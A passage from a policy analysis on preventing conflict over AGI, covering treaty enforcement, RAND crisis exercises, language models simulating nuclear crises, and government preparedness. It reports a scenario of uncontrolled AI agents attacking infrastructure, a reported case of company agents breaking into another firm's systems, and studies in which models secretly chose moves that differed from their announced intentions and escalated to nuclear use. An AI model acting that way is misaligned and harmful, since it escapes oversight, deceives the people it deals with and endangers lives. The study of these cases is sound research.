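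One objection is that an attack like this could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states would defend themselves against superintelligence regardless of a treaty's terms, and that written rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. Under these rules, an attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate for a proportionate attack or treat it as aggression.

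This is an improvement on threatening sabotage without a treaty. Governments would have an agreed limit and inspectors to check compliance, and a country that complied could keep using the AI it had. But the promise not to retaliate would be least reliable once an attack came, because the country under attack would already have broken the treaty or would say it was innocent. The Council could not settle the matter if the accused was China or the United States, since either could veto a finding against itself. The accused country's rival would then have to choose between protesting and attacking a nuclear power on its own authority.

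North Korea shows that even a much weaker country can be too dangerous to punish by force. In 1992, samples that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took suggested that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite pictures pointed to two undeclared waste sites, but North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul.

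The two governments negotiated a freeze on plutonium production instead, and it held for about eight years. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. The inspectors did their job well, but nobody found an acceptable way to act on what they discovered.

There are less violent ways to enforce an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Both would need secure hardware, which they expect to take two to five years to develop. Giving a rival a switch would also be dangerous, because the rival could use it to turn off much of a country's AI during an unrelated crisis.

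In Gan's model, a country responds to cheating by restarting its own AI programme rather than attacking. This is probably the most believable threat between nuclear powers, but it deters cheating only if the country making it would rather race than wait. The main example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent. When Gan uses the underlying scenario's 80 per cent risk, the leader would rather wait, so nothing deters cheating until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that shared Scher and colleagues' view of superintelligence would have even more trouble convincing a rival that it would restart, and so might see no alternative to force.

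## What have crisis exercises shown, and what can planners prepare?

In a crisis exercise, officials or experts face an invented emergency and decide what to do. The exercises on AGI suggest that a government would have to make its most important choices before it knew who had caused the crisis, whether a claim to have built AGI was true, or how long a rival's lead would last. Defence and foreign-policy staffs can prepare for much of this now. But they can't use exercises to estimate how likely a war is, because the designers choose the crisis and the players don't face real consequences.

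### What has RAND learned from its exercises?

RAND's Day After AGI exercises take two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where cabinet members discuss security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. After a briefing, the players recommend a response to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in a second turn. Notetakers record what the players wanted to know and what they wished the government had prepared.

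Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly its first year and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a crisis exercise about a race to AGI. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support. The players had to judge both claims, and the company had an obvious interest in being believed. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

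The players' advice depended heavily on whether they expected a lasting advantage. Those who did more seriously considered options that would help American AI but reduce crisis stability. They also favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

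This is useful evidence that beliefs about AGI affect what people recommend, though players who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to believe in a lasting advantage. The players also represented only the American side, so they could not see how a Chinese team would have reacted to their decisions. That is a serious gap in a game about stability.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are still spreading.

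During the first turn, the players didn't know who was behind the attack, and each suspect called for a response that conflicted with the others. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed Beijing's help at once to lock down networks. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive action, which is worrying because nobody could rule out another attack in the first days of a real crisis.

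In the game, the answer came after a week. In July, OpenAI took about that long to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it could search its own records. A government looking for someone else's agents might need much longer.

The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military command networks, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

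An example with invented numbers shows the value of such steps. Suppose a president can mobilise against China, ask it for help, or take only the no-regret steps. Mobilising leads to 10 units of harm if China is guilty and 60 if it is innocent. Asking for help leads to 10 units if China is innocent and 40 if it is guilty. Taking only the no-regret steps leads to 25 units either way. That choice has the lowest expected harm if the chance of Chinese guilt is between 50 and 70 per cent, and an early estimate could easily fall in that range.

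Only 17 of the 50 players in these four runs were current or former US officials, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts, so the results are weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave. They are better evidence of what a cabinet would need to know, because all four groups struggled with the question of who was responsible.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. These participants also wanted more information, and their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

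### When do players turn to force?

In Intelligence Rising, a board game that academics have been developing since 2019, teams play rival governments and companies. Usually four teams play for four to five hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying world-changing AI. The designers say concern about this has grown over time. Company teams tend to race, and often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Chip supply disruptions in the game slow AI development without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

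These results only partly fit the theory of preventive war. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, but the players who used force were trying to prevent a monopoly. Players who are losing may try anything, because nobody dies when they order a strike and the game ends that afternoon. The designers also put players in a race from the start because they want to make them aware of catastrophic risks.

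Even an exact count of the attacks would not give the probability of war, because the games do not measure how likely such a crisis is. Suppose players used force in three games out of ten. If a comparable crisis had a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, and real leaders behaved like the players, the chance of an attack would be 1.5 per cent. Real leaders would probably be more cautious.

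Exercises are better at finding gaps in a plan, but someone still has to act on the findings. In September 1964, senior American officials took part in SIGMA II, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. The results suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not break its will to fight and could draw in large numbers of American troops. The United States began sustained bombing the following March, and by the end of 1965 it had more than 180,000 troops in Vietnam.

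### What happens when language models play the leaders?

Researchers can simulate hundreds of crises cheaply by letting AI models make the decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment from 2024 in which five models each faced a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation. Developers have since replaced those models, but newer ones have also behaved aggressively in some crisis games.

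In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the move was accidental.

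The table gives the percentage of each model's appearances in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The last column is based on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options involved one. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

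Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won. In games with a time limit, it used them every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. A leader who expected a rival to have AGI within a year would face a deadline of sorts, but a human might not react as GPT-5.2 did.

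*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording and asking every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

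The two studies' results differ partly because of how they count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, which is still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while those in the other study answered single questions.

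The answers were also unstable. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect how the two countries' nuclear doctrines actually differ, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

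Wording and language can change the results too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such simulations can still help scholars test theories of nuclear strategy, which rest on very few historical crises. They could show that a theory depends on an assumption nobody had noticed. But a thousand simulated crises would mainly give a more precise picture of the model, and little evidence of how Xi Jinping or an American president would act.

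Jensen and colleagues' most useful result for planners may come from a check on their method, in which they repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models rejected the listed answers 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions instead. A staff that gives its president a choice between signing and refusing could easily leave out the same option. Staffs that use a model to suggest options should put the same question to it several times, change the order of the choices and swap the countries before they rely on the answer.

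### What warning signs should staffs watch for?

Scores on AI tests are a poor basis for warning. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts preferred to watch for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. Staffs could list specific signs of these capabilities and write down an innocent explanation for each sign before a crisis, when it is easier to think of one.

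| Sign | Why it may matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over most of a laboratory's research | Progress may soon accelerate | The agents do routine work while people choose the direction |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and travelling | They may have joined a secret project | Their employer fears losing them or their ideas |
| A company moves much of its compute from customers to internal work | It may be attempting a breakthrough | It is training its next commercial model |
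| Armed forces exercise with AI that plans operations unaided | The military balance may be changing | The demonstration is mostly for show |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. A similar silence in AI research would be a much weaker warning, because commercial secrecy is now so common in the field.

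No single sign in the table would justify force, but several together could justify gathering more intelligence, questioning the rival or meeting with the company concerned. Planners should decide in advance which of these steps each combination of signs calls for, and how long to keep a warning active if nothing confirms it. Otherwise, old suspicions could accumulate until a harmless event seemed to confirm them all.

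### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Some players in Two Moonshots favoured aggressive responses that would have bypassed normal procedures. A government can guard against this by designing a faster procedure beforehand. The procedure could let officials isolate a government network within minutes on their own authority, but reserve any operation against a foreign AI programme for the president. Before deciding, the president would see a short statement of what the agencies know, what they are guessing and which of them disagree. The statement should also include what the operation would achieve if the main guess was wrong.

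Attribution requires at least two judgements: whose agent caused the damage, and whether anyone ordered it to. An official who says "we have high confidence that it was Chinese" may mean only the first, but a president may well take it to mean both. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to answer both questions quickly. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

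AI companies therefore need to be part of the plan. Each major developer could name someone the government can call at any hour, keep records of what its agents do, and agree to search those records within a fixed time. The government also needs a way to test a company's claim to have built AGI, and staff who can run the test without relying on the company. In Two Moonshots, some players suggested giving companies access to sensitive or classified data to speed up their work. A government in a hurry might offer this before considering how a rival would interpret it.

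### What could a government do short of force?

Besides the no-regret steps, the players in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to switch off particular robots, vehicles and infrastructure without shutting everything down. They doubted that the government could do this. It would need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them foreign, and perhaps physical switches that a compromised network couldn't override. The players also asked for estimates of the economic harm from an emergency shutdown, which could hurt many people who had escaped the original attack.

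The players worried that other states would exploit the confusion and wanted ways to deter them. Mobilising forces to do this could alarm China just when the United States needed its help. Planners should therefore accompany any deterrence plan with a message explaining the forces' purpose, and commanders should know which movements to avoid.

Staff could draft messages before a crisis, when they are easier to write. They could prepare one for an incident with an unknown cause, one for an American AI agent that has damaged Chinese systems, and one for a Chinese agent that has damaged American systems. The second is probably the most valuable, because few officials will want to draft an admission during a crisis. The players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI. The incident channel agreed in September could serve as one if both governments rehearsed using it.

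Planners need separate messages for allies, particularly those that host American data centres and might have to disconnect one quickly. The public will also need clear instructions. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. One group pointed out that a rogue AI might already have compromised the telephone and internet networks, so planners would need another way to reach people.

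### What have governments done?

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led jointly by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must examine how AI might develop towards AGI, what rivals are doing, and how the armed forces could use such systems and keep them under human control. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report would help much more to prevent a war if it also examined how Beijing might react to American progress and who would manage a crisis.

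The Pentagon is short of people to supervise the AI it already has. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The department was then reporting 378 uses of AI and had just adopted a strategy that prioritises speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by Congress's auditors, recommends that the Pentagon's chief AI official address the staff shortage and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum that discusses such problems. The office wasn't set up to manage an AGI crisis, but its vacancies suggest that the department may also struggle to find people who can analyse a rogue model overnight.

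Members of Congress met privately with Cyber Command and the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA) and AI office before a public hearing on advanced AI in March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day scenario exercise that spring with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

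Governments can also prepare for cooperation they do not yet want. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a proposal with five lines of work for keeping future engagement with China possible, on the premise that this serves American interests. Such preparation makes sense even for someone who distrusts Beijing, because after a serious accident the two governments might suddenly want to work together and have only days to decide what to share.

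Some safety knowledge would be risky to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help developers who are short of chips. Before a crisis, officials could sort safety information by how risky it is to share. They could start by sharing the time of an incident and the network addresses involved, which would usually reveal much less than a test or a research method.

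A willing president and a prepared list may not be enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow through, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Turnover among senior officials makes this worse in Washington. An exercise that included the career staff who would remain after an election might help more than another exercise for cabinet members.

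### Could a briefing make an attack more likely?

Preparation requires leaders to take AGI seriously, but leaders who do may find a preventive attack more tempting. Clark thinks the risk of a future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will change everything. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI. An uninformed leader might also panic if a company suddenly announced AGI.

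A briefing can present AGI as alarmingly powerful and still give a leader good reasons not to attack. For an attack to look worthwhile, the leader must also expect the rival's lead to last and believe that a strike could prevent that lead without starting a general war.

One way to do this is to estimate each belief separately. Suppose advisers see a 50 per cent chance that a rival will reach AGI within three years. If it does, they see a 30 per cent chance that its lead would be decisive, and in that case a 20 per cent chance that a strike would have stopped it. A strike would achieve its purpose only if all three held, and the chance of that is 3 per cent. If the advisers also saw a 10 per cent chance that a strike would start a general war, the president could see that a strike was more than three times as likely to start a war as to achieve its purpose.

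These figures are invented, and real ones would be disputed. Doubling the first three would raise the result from 3 to 24 per cent. The briefing should therefore give ranges and identify the estimate that experts disagree about most. It should use numbers, because experts can agree on a phrase but mean different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence agencies called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write the assessment, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

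A low figure could make a leader complacent, so the same briefing should include decisions worth making whichever estimate is right, such as setting up backup communications and agreements with AI companies. It should also cover the danger of losing control of AI, which made some players in Two Moonshots more willing to deal with Beijing. But this danger might also lead a government to attack a rival it thought was about to lose control. Another page could describe American progress as a Chinese adviser would present it to Xi. A president who saw how threatening that looked might be slower to assume that Chinese precautions were preparations for an attack.

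Nobody seems to have tested whether such a briefing would work. RAND could do so with little extra effort, because it already runs the same scenario with many groups. It could tell half the groups that the first state to build AGI will probably dominate the rest, and give the other half the separate estimates. If the groups given the estimates prepared just as thoroughly but recommended fewer attacks, officials would have a better way to brief a president than raising alarm or saying nothing.
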